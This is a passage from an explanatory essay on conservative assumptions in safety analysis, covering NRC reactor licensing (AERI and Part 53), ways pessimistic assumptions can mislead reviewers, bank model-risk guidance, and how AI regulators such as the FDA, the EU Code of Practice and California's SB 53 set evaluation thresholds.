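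The calculation for the cancer goal is short. Let f be the yearly frequency of the accident, D the average total dose that one accident gives to people within ten miles, and k the risk of fatal cancer per rem. The reactor meets the goal if

f × D × k ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁶.

A common round figure for k in radiation protection is 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 in 10,000 per rem. The draft guide gives no value for k or for the goal, so this is an illustration and not the NRC's own calculation. With one accident a year, the largest permissible average dose is

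D = 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (1 × 5 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.004 rem,

or 4 millirem. An average American receives that much from natural sources in about five days. The calculation assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose even when the dose is this small.

The permissible dose rises as the assumed frequency falls:

| Assumed frequency | Largest average dose within ten miles |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 4 millirem |
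| Once in 10 years | 40 millirem |
| Once in 100 years | 400 millirem |

If the average dose is below 4 millirem, the reactor meets the cancer goal even assuming one accident a year. The applicant then needs no better estimate of the frequency and only has to explain why that assumption is clearly very conservative. At 100 millirem, the applicant would have to show that the accident happens no more than once in 25 years, which requires some of the evidence on frequencies that AERI was meant to make unnecessary. The applicant also has to check the goal for early deaths, but a few millirem is far too little to kill anyone quickly.

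### Looking for weaknesses and keeping the analysis current

A result below the safety goals does not show the designer which parts of the plant matter most. Owners of existing reactors have usually found their weak points with a PRA, so the staff asked AERI applicants to look for theirs in other ways. This search covers every accident on the list, as well as severe accidents that are not on it.

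The applicant first searches for vulnerabilities, which the staff defined as excessive reliance on a single design feature. It asks whether a severe accident could follow from one broken component, one wrong action by an operator, or the loss of a support system such as the power supply. It also looks for places where a single fire, flood or burst pipe could disable several systems.

The search also covers cliff-edge effects, where a small change in conditions makes the outcome abruptly worse. If a flood barrier is two metres high, for example, a flood of 1.9 metres does no damage, but one of 2.1 metres might reach all the electrical equipment. The staff expected designers to remove any vulnerability they found or justify leaving it.

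The applicant then collects "risk insights", such as which accidents are more frequent and which features make them milder or more severe. Rough frequencies are enough, and a ranking may suffice where the applicant cannot estimate them.

Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that the plant does not depend on any one of them. The applicant must show that the failure of a single barrier would not cause a severe accident and that the design does not rely too heavily on procedures. In the earlier draft, the staff gave the example of a plant that depends too much on emergency planning to limit harm from an accident.

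An independent reviewer must check the analysis. The plant's owner must update it at least every five years until the plant closes for good, and check each time whether the chosen accident is still the worst one. If a change to the plant or new data means a different accident is now the worst, the owner must repeat the comparison with the safety goals.

AERI therefore replaces most of the calculations in a PRA but keeps the search for things that can go wrong. The worst accident sets an upper limit on the harm, and the rest of the method makes up for conservative analysis being a poor guide to priorities.

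### Whether yearly accidents make the method unusable

The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental research group that supports nuclear power, objected to the assumption of one accident a year. The institute's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Break With Reality* describes a reactor that has the worst possible accident every year for forty years, returning to service each time. The reactor damaged at Three Mile Island in 1979 never ran again. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Breakthrough Institute tells NRC to go back to the drawing board*, the group called the assumption a "poison pill" that would rule out all reactors except those with practically no risk of exposing the public to radiation.

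Breakthrough gives the dose limits as 2.5 rem in the first year and 0.46 rem in each later year, or about 25 rem over fifty years, but both 2022 drafts allow 3 rem in the first year and 0.5 rem in each later year. NRC staff explain in *Response to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023) that they changed the entry conditions between two meetings in October and November 2022, after outside comments and their own calculations. Breakthrough was probably criticising this revised version.

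Breakthrough's calculation also combines two parts of the method that the staff kept separate. It multiplies the 25 rem by forty accidents to get a total dose of 1,002 rem. But the limits at 100 metres apply to one accident, and the staff said that the dose estimate does not use a frequency. The applicant uses the yearly frequency only when comparing the risk to people within ten miles with the safety goals.

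The draft guide assumes one accident a year, but the staff called this "one acceptable approach" and were willing to review other frequencies case by case if the applicant justified them. Breakthrough wanted the guide to assume one accident per licence period. For a forty-year licence, that would raise the permissible average dose from 4 to 160 millirem.

A bounding assumption also doesn't have to be possible. The staff themselves called the yearly frequency "not realistic" in the earlier draft. But a useful reactor must still be able to pass, and whether one can depends on how much lower the average dose within ten miles is than the dose at 100 metres.

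For a rough estimate, we can assume that people live evenly spread across the ten-mile circle, that the release drifts over one-sixteenth of it, and that the dose falls about 32-fold for each tenfold increase in distance. The average dose is then about one 9,000th of the dose at 100 metres. A reactor that only just met the 2022 limit of 27.5 rem would give people within ten miles an average of about 3 millirem, and would meet the cancer goal even with an accident every year.

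The true ratio depends on the site and the release. If the average dose were one thousandth of the dose at 100 metres, the same reactor would give people 27.5 millirem on average and fail. The designer would have to cut the release to about a seventh of its size or justify an accident frequency of about once in seven years. That could be difficult, but it is far less demanding than cutting the release to practically zero.

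Breakthrough's practical argument is stronger. The staff did not explain how to justify a lower frequency without a PRA, so an applicant who needed a lower frequency could not know in advance what the NRC would accept. A designer might reasonably decide that a full PRA was the safer choice.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had the opposite concern, warning in November 2022 that the new entry conditions might admit reactors with more power and more radioactive material than the method was suited to. It recommended testing the conditions on a range of designs and power levels. The committee still liked the general approach and wanted the NRC to offer it under the older licensing rules too. The NRC staff replied that this went beyond the Part 53 project, but that applicants could already ask for an exemption to use a similar process.

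### What the final rule kept

The NRC staff sent their draft of the proposed rule to the commissioners on 1 March 2023. It contained two sets of requirements. Framework A relied heavily on PRA, while Framework B followed the older licensing rules more closely and included AERI.

*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2024) records the commissioners' decision of 4 March 2024. They approved most of Framework A and rejected Framework B, so the rule no longer included AERI. They gave no reason. They asked the staff to write a paper on other ways to use Framework B, including a less prescriptive rule with the methods in separate guidance, and to consider AERI in that paper.

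The commissioners also decided to have each applicant propose its own measure of the plant's total risk, instead of writing the safety goals for early death and cancer into the rule. The Breakthrough Institute had argued in January 2022 that these goals were unsuitable as a performance measure. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) points out that the NRC had used measures of total risk for decades to inform its decisions but had not formally required them. In the same decision, the commissioners permitted bounding or simplified methods under Part 53.

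The proposed rule of October 2024 still required a PRA that covered all hazards. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, asked the NRC to require a broader "risk evaluation" instead. It cited the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing that mentions alternatives to PRA. The NRC (2026) received 152 submissions on the proposal, including the Alliance's, and divided them into 915 comments in its response.

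The final rule of March 2026 goes further than the proposal. According to Nuclear News, NRC officials listed the wording on alternative risk approaches among the parts they had expanded. The central provision, *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* in the eCFR (the government's online version of federal regulations), no longer requires a PRA and also accepts other systematic risk evaluations.

The NRC dropped AERI as a separate route but kept the broader idea that an applicant can support its case with something other than a PRA. The provision contains no dose limits at 100 metres for choosing an alternative to PRA, no ban on counting active safety systems and no assumption that the accident happens every year. Subpart R, which was to contain AERI, is also missing from the list of subparts in the NRC's response to comments.

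The final rule is more flexible than AERI, because an applicant can propose an alternative without first proving that the worst accident is mild. It is also less specific about what will pass. An applicant has to persuade the NRC that its chosen method is good enough, whereas it could have compared its results with published dose limits and a suggested frequency under AERI.

A single worst accident would probably not be enough. The risk evaluation has to help the applicant choose which accidents to design for, decide which equipment is important to safety and assess defence in depth. It also has to cover human errors, equipment failures, external hazards and every operating state that could lead to an uncontrolled release. These requirements resemble the later steps of AERI. The owner must again update the evaluation at least every five years.

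The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* takes a much more favourable view of the final rule, calling it a viable way to license new reactors and praising its flexibility over methods of analysis.

### The 2026 proposal on accident thresholds

In mid-2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed further changes. It responded to a May 2025 executive order that told the agency to focus reactor safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks" and, where feasible, to base its thresholds on data.

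The proposed rule would define two groups of events in Part 50, the oldest of the reactor licensing rules. Design basis events are broadly those a plant's designers must plan for in full, and beyond design basis events are more extreme. An accompanying draft guide, DG-1454, contains thresholds for sorting events into these groups and describes how much analysis each group needs. It also explains how to choose the limits engineers use when designing equipment.

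The proposal saves work in a different way from AERI. An AERI applicant could assume an accident worse than any credible one, and did not need to know its frequency if the consequences were mild enough. Under the proposal, an applicant would save work by showing that an event belongs in a group that needs less analysis. If the applicant argues that the event is rare, it needs good evidence about the event's frequency, because an estimate that is too low could mean that a serious accident gets too little analysis.

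None of the major provisions the NRC lists in the proposal would bring back AERI, but one would give risk calculations a larger role after a plant is licensed. The owner could use numerical results to show that a change does not raise risk by more than a minimal amount, which is one of the tests for making the change without prior NRC approval.

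## How conservative analyses mislead and how reviewers find out

An analyst can choose a pessimistic value for every uncertain input and still mislead the regulator. An assumption that overstates a plant's total risk may understate the effect of changing the plant, and several reasonable allowances can multiply into an implausible figure. Reviewers can catch many of these errors with simple recalculations if the analyst has listed the assumptions.

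### An overestimate that hides a change

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses its outside electricity supply 0.1 times a year. Safety system A then fails with probability 0.001, and its backup, system B, with probability 0.05. The core suffers damage only if both fail. If the two failures are independent, the core damage frequency (CDF) from this event is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

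The owner wants to remove B, which is expensive to maintain. Without B, every failure of A leads to core damage, and the core damage frequency rises to 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ per year. The increase of 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ is more than nine times the largest increase the NRC would normally consider.

Suppose the analyst had little data on B and "conservatively" assumed that it always fails. The calculated CDF is then 10⁻⁴ a year with or without B, so removing B appears to have no effect, even though it makes this accident 20 times as frequent.

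Less extreme assumptions about B also hide part of the rise:

| Assumed failure probability of B | CDF with B | CDF without B | Calculated rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (true value) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 |

If f is the frequency of the event and a and b are the failure probabilities of A and B, removing B raises the CDF by f × a × (1 − b). Overestimating f or a makes the rise look larger, which is the safe direction, but overestimating b makes it look smaller. To estimate the rise conservatively without data on B, the analyst should assume that B never fails. That gives 10⁻⁴, about 5 percent above the true rise. The same assumption would underestimate the plant's total risk before the change, because it rules out accidents in which both A and B fail.

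Reviewers can look for this error with a standard measure, risk achievement worth, which is the risk when a component has failed divided by the normal risk. Counting only this accident, the true value for B is 20, but in the conservative model it is 1, as if B did not exist. When a backup safety system has a value of 1, the reviewer can ask the licensee to repeat the calculation with a realistic failure probability. AI uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The same error can affect them if the evaluator overestimates how well people do without the model.

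### Exaggerated contributors

A crude estimate can also distort the ranking of risks. Suppose a plant's true CDF is 2 × 10⁻⁵, with 10⁻⁵ from pipe breaks, 6 × 10⁻⁶ from power failures and 4 × 10⁻⁶ from fires. The analyst models pipe breaks and power failures realistically but assumes that every fire destroys everything in its room, which raises the fire estimate to 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. The total rises to 10⁻⁴, and fires appear to account for 84 percent of it.

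Halving the risk from pipe breaks would cut the true core damage frequency (CDF) by 5 × 10⁻⁶, more than preventing every fire in the plant would. But an owner who can afford only one improvement would probably spend the money on fire protection.

*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) notes that mixing conservative and best-estimate elements in a probabilistic risk assessment can skew the picture of where the highest risks lie. The guide is voluntary and comes from British nuclear operators in the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum.

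A reviewer should be suspicious when the crudest estimates are at the top of the ranking. The analyst can then refine those estimates before anyone acts on them. If fires still rank first after a realistic analysis, the owner has a good reason to address them first.

### Caution that an optimistic assumption cancels

The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum describes a safety case whose author knew of two fires at a facility in ten years. The author argued that new precautions would prevent any more, and used a fire frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. The facility's record suggests a frequency of 0.2 a year, 2,000 times as high.

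Suppose the author had also assumed that each fire releases 100 times as much radioactive material as a best estimate would. A reviewer who checked only that assumption would find the analysis very cautious, but the calculated risk would still be 20 times too low unless the precautions had cut the number of fires at least twentyfold.

So besides counting the pessimistic assumptions, the reviewer needs to know how pessimistic each one is and whether any others are optimistic. Under Britain's Safety Assessment Principles, which the nuclear regulator uses to judge safety cases, operators should identify areas of optimism and uncertainty along with any conservatism they claim.

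The British operators consider an optimistic input defensible if the calculation as a whole stays conservative. Drouin and colleagues are stricter about combining likelihood with consequences. If only one of the two is pessimistic, they want the other to be realistic. The British approach is more flexible, but it works only if the analyst can estimate the size of both the optimistic and the conservative errors.

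An operator can also use the same conservatism several times. Suppose an estimated dose is four times too high. The operator discovers a worn filter that doubles the true dose, and argues that the factor of four covers it. Later the operator finds 50 percent more radioactive material than expected, and learns that workers stay in the area twice as long. Each problem alone fits within the factor of four, but together they multiply the dose by 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6, so the original estimate is too low. To prevent this, the operator can keep a running record of how much of the original conservatism is left.

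### Abrupt changes just outside the cases analysed

Pessimistic numbers give little protection if the analyst has missed a cliff edge, an abrupt worsening of the outcome. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives the example of a liquid whose radioactivity varies. At the top of the range, the liquid may be radioactive enough to heat itself significantly, which makes new kinds of accident possible. An analyst who studied only liquid of average radioactivity could multiply the calculated dose by ten and still leave out those accidents.

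The guide also includes real figures for the radioactivity of 10,000 waste consignments. The average is 0.3 gigabecquerels, and 99 percent are at or below 3.4, but the highest is 29. British analysts use a worker dose of 20 millisieverts (2 rem) as one threshold for deciding whether a possible accident needs design basis analysis, the part of the safety case that must be conservative. If an accident with a 3.4 gigabecquerel consignment would give a worker 19 millisieverts, it falls just below the threshold. The same accident with the most radioactive consignment would give about 160.

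The analyst could treat every consignment as if it were the most radioactive one, but this might require costly precautions for thousands of harmless containers. The British operators suggest treating the most radioactive 1 percent as a separate case. That case is 100 times less frequent, and staff can handle those containers with extra protection where they can identify them.

A reviewer can look for cliff edges by asking the licensee to rerun the analysis with values slightly beyond each boundary. Interpreting the results still takes engineering judgement. A building will probably suffer only gradual damage in an earthquake a little stronger than its designers planned for, so assuming total collapse may be too pessimistic, but a tsunami slightly higher than the sea wall could be catastrophic. Novel technology needs particular care because engineers have less experience of its unusual failures.

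### Pessimistic inputs multiplied together

To estimate the dose from an accident, an analyst might multiply the amount of radioactive material by the fraction that escapes and the fraction that gets through the filters. If the analyst sets all three values ten times higher than their best estimates, the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high. The British operators warn that analysts often don't notice how quickly such factors multiply.

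Setting every input to a high value can greatly overstate the dose. Suppose the dose is the product of n independent inputs, and the 95th percentile of each is ten times its median. Suppose also that each input follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution with a long upper tail that is common in dose calculations. Setting all n inputs to their 95th percentiles gives 10ⁿ times the median dose. The 95th percentile of the dose itself is only 10^√n times the median, because the inputs are unlikely to all be high at once.

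| Number of inputs | All inputs at their 95th percentile | True 95th percentile of the dose | Chance that the dose exceeds the analyst's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 26 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 54 | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 280 | 1 in 36,000 |

The doses in the table are multiples of the median. With six inputs, an analyst who wanted 95 percent confidence has overshot the right figure by a factor of more than 3,000. The overshoot is smaller if the inputs share a cause and tend to be high together, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the inputs are independent before asking an analyst to remove pessimism.

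The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum concludes that the analysis as a whole has to be conservative, but not every element in it. As a rule of thumb, it recommends values near the 95th percentile for about two inputs and the mean for the rest. It adapted this rule from an American nuclear security bulletin, which suggested one or two such inputs.

For the four inputs in the table, the rule gives about 710 times the median dose, which is seven times the true 95th percentile but one-fourteenth of the fully pessimistic figure. The rule can also give a dose below the true 95th percentile when there are many inputs with little uncertainty. With ten inputs that each have a 95th percentile only 1.5 times their median, it gives roughly the 91st percentile.

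An analyst also has to know whether "best estimate" refers to the mean, the median or the most likely value. In a skewed distribution, the most likely value can be far below the mean. The British operators prefer the mean because it reflects rare high values.

Running a best-estimate calculation alongside the conservative one shows how far apart they are. One British operator that routinely produced both found that its conservative estimate of doses from material inside the body was about 200 times its best estimate. When it reviewed the assumptions, it found that the "best estimate" already contained many conservative ones and was cautious enough by itself.

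### Caution that makes a plant less safe

An assumption can be safe for one purpose and unsafe for another. In one British plant, designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they expected, but gave little or no thought to overcooling. When the tank turned out to be too cold, staff shut down two coils and ran the others at low flow. If an unused coil had leaked, radioactive liquid could have filled it and flowed out past the shielding when staff restarted the coil. A later safety review found the problem before anyone received an unusual dose.

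Excessive caution about accidents can also increase routine exposure. If overestimating the accident risk leads to more inspections, maintenance workers may receive more radiation over the years than the inspections prevent. Excessive caution can also delay the dismantling of an old facility, which leaves the hazard in place for longer.

Sometimes the precaution is useless. A British operator installed an interlock that locks a door when it detects gamma radiation, to keep workers away from fuel on a ramp. During a test, staff brought fuel up the ramp and the door still opened. The interlock was working, but the radiation was too weak to trigger it or to be a real concern.

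The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum traces another case to poor communication. A ventilated store holds heat-producing packages, and a safety analyst asks specialists whether the packages could release radioactive material if the ventilation fails. After four weeks, the specialists reply that they cannot prove a release is impossible. The analyst assumes a release, and several weeks later the safety case requires another fan, a separate power supply, a generator and yearly emergency drills.

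The analyst goes back to the specialists only at this point. They had spent little time on the question, had ignored heat loss by conduction and had assumed that nobody would restart the ventilation. A more careful calculation shows that no release could reasonably occur. The first answer was accurate, but the analyst treated a lack of proof as evidence of danger. But if the assumed release had met the safety criteria without any changes to the store, the analyst would not have needed to ask again.

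The guide lists four symptoms of an overly conservative safety case:

- It is larger, more complex and more expensive than expected.
- It identifies many shortfalls, while a similar or more hazardous facility elsewhere has few or none after a valid safety case process.
- It requires far more safety measures than such a facility.
- The owner and other people involved do not find it credible.

These symptoms can have other causes. A safety case may be expensive because the plant is dangerous, so a reviewer still has to find the assumption that is too pessimistic.

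### How emergency cooling rules moved towards best estimates

American rules for emergency core cooling show what can happen when a regulator prescribes conservative assumptions and better data arrive later. The emergency core cooling system supplies water to a reactor core after a pipe breaks. Since January 1974, the owner of a water-cooled reactor has had to calculate how well this system would work. Two of the main limits are that the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, must not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and that no more than 17 percent of its thickness may oxidise.

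Appendix K to the reactor licensing rules in Part 50 prescribed many of the assumptions for this calculation. For example, the analyst had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power, and that decay heat, the heat the fuel gives off after shutdown, was 20 percent higher than a 1971 industry standard predicted. The rules did not let the analyst adjust the result for the possibility that some of these assumptions were too pessimistic.

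This gave reviewers a common method, but not a realistic prediction of what would happen in an accident. According to *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, the prescribed model was unsuitable for predicting actual results, and there was no quantitative assessment of how conservative it was.

Over the following years, the NRC and others did extensive research, which the NRC compiled in its *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*. One series of experiments simulated large pipe breaks in a small test reactor, and the measured cladding temperatures stayed well below the licensing limit.

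The calculated temperature also mattered commercially, because it could limit how much power a reactor was allowed to produce. One regulatory analysis estimated that lowering the calculated peak by 100°F (56°C) could let a plant raise its power by 10 percent.

In a paper on possible changes to the rule, NRC staff discussed prescribed models that were more conservative than the data justified or "obviously unrealistic". One option was to replace only those models. Another was to allow realistic models but lower the temperature and oxidation limits, which would move the caution from the calculation into the limits. A third was to keep the limits and require an evaluation of the uncertainty in the whole calculation.

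The final version closely followed the third option and kept the limits of 2,200°F and 17 percent. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed it in May 1988, and the agency published it that September as *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria*.

Engineers call the new method "best estimate plus uncertainty". The analyst builds a realistic model, tests it against experiments and gives each important input a range of values. The analyst must then show a high probability that the result will stay within the limits. NRC staff accepted 95 percent as high enough in *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989). This is stricter than the NRC's use of the mean for changes in CDF.

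A common way to do this is to run the model 59 times with randomly chosen inputs and take the highest temperature. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The analyst can therefore be 95 percent confident that the highest result is at or above the 95th percentile. Each run combines high values for some inputs with low values for others, which avoids the extreme temperatures produced by setting every input to its worst value.

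Suppose an Appendix K calculation gives 2,150°F, while the realistic method gives a best estimate of 1,500°F and a 95th percentile of 1,850°F. Both methods show the reactor meeting the 2,200°F limit. If the owner then discovers that older fuel runs 100°F hotter than expected, the Appendix K result rises to 2,250°F and fails, but the realistic result still has a margin of 250°F. The reactor is equally safe whichever method is used. The realistic method removes some of the pessimism hidden in the Appendix K result, giving the owner a margin to measure and use.

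The realistic method needs far more evidence. The 59 runs account only for the uncertainties the analyst included, and an error in the model could affect every run. Reviewers therefore have to examine the experiments behind the model and the range chosen for each input, whereas with Appendix K they could mostly check that the analyst had followed the rules.

The NRC kept the older method. In June 2000, it again described both methods as acceptable and changed Appendix K so that owners could assume less than 102 percent power if they showed that their instruments measured power accurately enough.

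### What American bank supervisors said about conservatism

Banks use models to estimate losses on loans, set prices and decide how much capital they need. They can compare many of their predictions with actual losses, which nuclear analysts can rarely do for severe accidents. Even so, bank supervisors were wary of claims that a model was conservative.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Also known as SR 11-7, it was the main American text on model risk in banking for 15 years. The agencies accepted that a bank could deal with uncertainty by making a model's inputs or results more pessimistic. They called this an effective tool if well informed, but "not an excuse to avoid improving models".

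They wanted banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed, and to explain it to the model's users. One reason was that an extreme value may not be extreme enough if it comes from the wrong distribution. Suppose a bank uses data from calm years to estimate that its yearly losses vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 percent. If losses are normally distributed, the 99th percentile is a loss of 2.3 percent, which looks like a cautious choice. But if the true standard deviation is 3 percent, the 99th percentile is a loss of 7 percent.

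In a complex model, it can be hard to tell whether an assumption is conservative. For example, a bank might assume that customers will repay their mortgages early. This is pessimistic about the interest the bank will earn, but optimistic about the cash it will have available. An assumption that is conservative at first may also stop being so as markets change.

The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that banks use sensitivity analysis and stress tests to show that a model is conservative. The bank changes the inputs, including to extreme values, and checks whether the results move in the expected direction. The regulators also noted that people may start to disregard a model if its results are too pessimistic.

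The agencies wanted independent experts to challenge models, with enough authority to get them changed. The people who use a model can spot mistakes, but they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A bank's lending department might complain when a model overstates losses and say nothing when it understates them.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The OCC announced the change and rescinded its copy of the 2011 text in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is shorter and does not mention conservatism. It drops the warning against using conservatism as a substitute for a better model and the request to define and measure it.

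The agencies still describe some of the same checks as sound practice. Banks should understand a model's limitations, have independent experts challenge it and compare its results with what happens. These checks could reveal that a bank had overstated its conservatism, although the comparison with outcomes may come too late for rare, large losses. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

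The new guidance covers traditional statistical models and simpler forms of AI. It excludes generative AI, which produces material such as text or images, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide what controls these systems need, guided by their existing risk management. The OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use AI.

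On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it covers subjects such as permitted uses, human oversight and recovery from failures, but creates no new requirements for banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, adds that a single round of validation may not be enough. The same AI system can give different answers to the same question, and its behaviour can change when a supplier updates it. A bank that had shown its system to be cautious before an update might have to test it again.

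## Choosing the decision and the limit an AI evaluation must meet

A reactor owner can check whether an omission from its evaluation matters, because it knows what the NRC is deciding and which limit the result must stay below. An AI developer often knows neither. Suppose a model solves 12 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If the limit is 80 percent, a rough test is good enough. If the limit is 15 percent, a better prompt could push the score past it and change the decision, so the developer has to test much more carefully. Without a limit, the developer cannot tell how careful the test must be.

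American drug regulators have drafted a procedure for matching the evidence about an AI model to a decision. The rules for general-purpose models are less complete, and most let developers set their own limits.

### AI models in drug decisions

Drug companies use AI to predict side effects, analyse trial data and check products in the factory. According to the web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, the drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023. In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the FDA proposed seven steps for showing that such a model is credible.

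The company first states the question the model will help answer. It then defines the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use with it. Next it rates the model risk, plans and runs tests of the model, and reports the results. Finally, the company and the FDA consider whether the model is adequate for that use.

Model risk has two parts. Model influence is the weight of the model's output compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is the harm that could follow from a wrong answer, including how likely that harm is. The higher the model risk, the stricter the performance criteria and the more the FDA may ask to see.

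One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to predict which participants are at low risk, so that they can go home. The prediction would be the only basis for that decision, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of a mistake is also high, because someone could have a dangerous reaction away from the hospital. The model risk is therefore high.

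The FDA's example ends there, but we can use invented numbers to derive a limit from the decision. Suppose 1,000 people take the drug, 20 of them will have the reaction, and the model puts 800 in the low-risk group. If "low risk" means a chance of at most 1 in 1,000, then on average no more than 0.8 of those 800 people may have the reaction. The model therefore has to catch at least 19.2 of the 20 cases, or 96 percent. A model that catches 90 percent would fail, because two of the people it sent home would have the reaction there. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a model that sent everyone home would be right about 98 percent of them.

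The company can also make this model conservative by keeping every doubtful case in hospital, since an unnecessary night there does far less harm than a missed reaction.

The FDA lists five possible outcomes when the evidence falls short. The company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, or change its modelling approach. Otherwise, it has to drop or revise the proposed use. For Drug A, the company might add a blood test before anyone goes home. These options are close to what a reactor licensee does when it upgrades its analysis or narrows its request.

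In a second example, an AI system checks from images whether vials of Drug B contain the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the factory also measures a sample from every batch separately. This other evidence makes the model's influence low, so the FDA rates the model risk as medium.

The framework sets no numerical limits. The company proposes its criteria, and the FDA encourages it to discuss them before testing. The framework is still a draft, which the FDA labels non-binding and not for implementation. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the agency's commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer had all left, which makes the pace of its AI work hard to predict.

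### General-purpose models and the EU Code of Practice

Unlike the maker of Drug A, which can name one question to answer with its model, the developer of a general-purpose AI model has millions of users and cannot name a single question that covers them all. The rules for general-purpose models therefore mostly start from the harms these models might cause.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of limit. A compute limit applies to the amount of calculation used to train a model, a capability limit to what the model can do, and a risk limit to the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend compute limits only as a first filter, because training compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger. The EU's AI Act uses a compute limit as a first filter, classing general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵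 arithmetic operations as posing "systemic risk" and giving their developers extra duties.

Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet those duties. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, based most of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) on the Code's safety chapter. A developer that follows the Code always has to analyse four risks:

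- large-scale cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the developer defines tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that its models have not reached. It also sets out the safeguards each tier needs. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.

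The Code does not specify where to set the tiers. In METR's sample policy, a model reaches the cyberattack tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer could choose another limit. If its models have already passed this one, the developer also needs to define a higher tier.

The developer must also include a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model's abilities after testing, tests that failed to draw out its full ability, and safeguards that people may get around. With METR's eight-hour limit, a developer might introduce the safeguards once its model can solve four-hour challenges, which leaves a twofold margin. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so the developer has to explain why twofold is enough.

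The Code also sets standards for the tests. A result needs internal validity, which means the test measures what the evaluators think it measures. If a model fails a hacking challenge because its internet connection dropped, the failure is not evidence of how well it can hack. The result also needs external validity, which means it holds outside the test, and other people must be able to reproduce it. Evaluators have to use state-of-the-art elicitation and need enough time, staff and computing power.

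A developer can do less if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable. Broadly, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no new route to harm and no design difference that would make the new model more dangerous. This is a form of screening, and it depends on benchmarks that can tell the two models apart, since the new model may be far more capable even if both score 100 percent.

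Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can challenge a developer whose tiers or margins are too weak to meet the Act's requirements, but it does not approve models before release.

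### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they use the results when deciding whether to release a model.

A risk limit needs both a severity and a likelihood. California's law sets the severity by defining a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of such an incident but does not set a maximum likelihood.

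*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, explains the reasoning. AI companies have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Lawmakers also hope to collect evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

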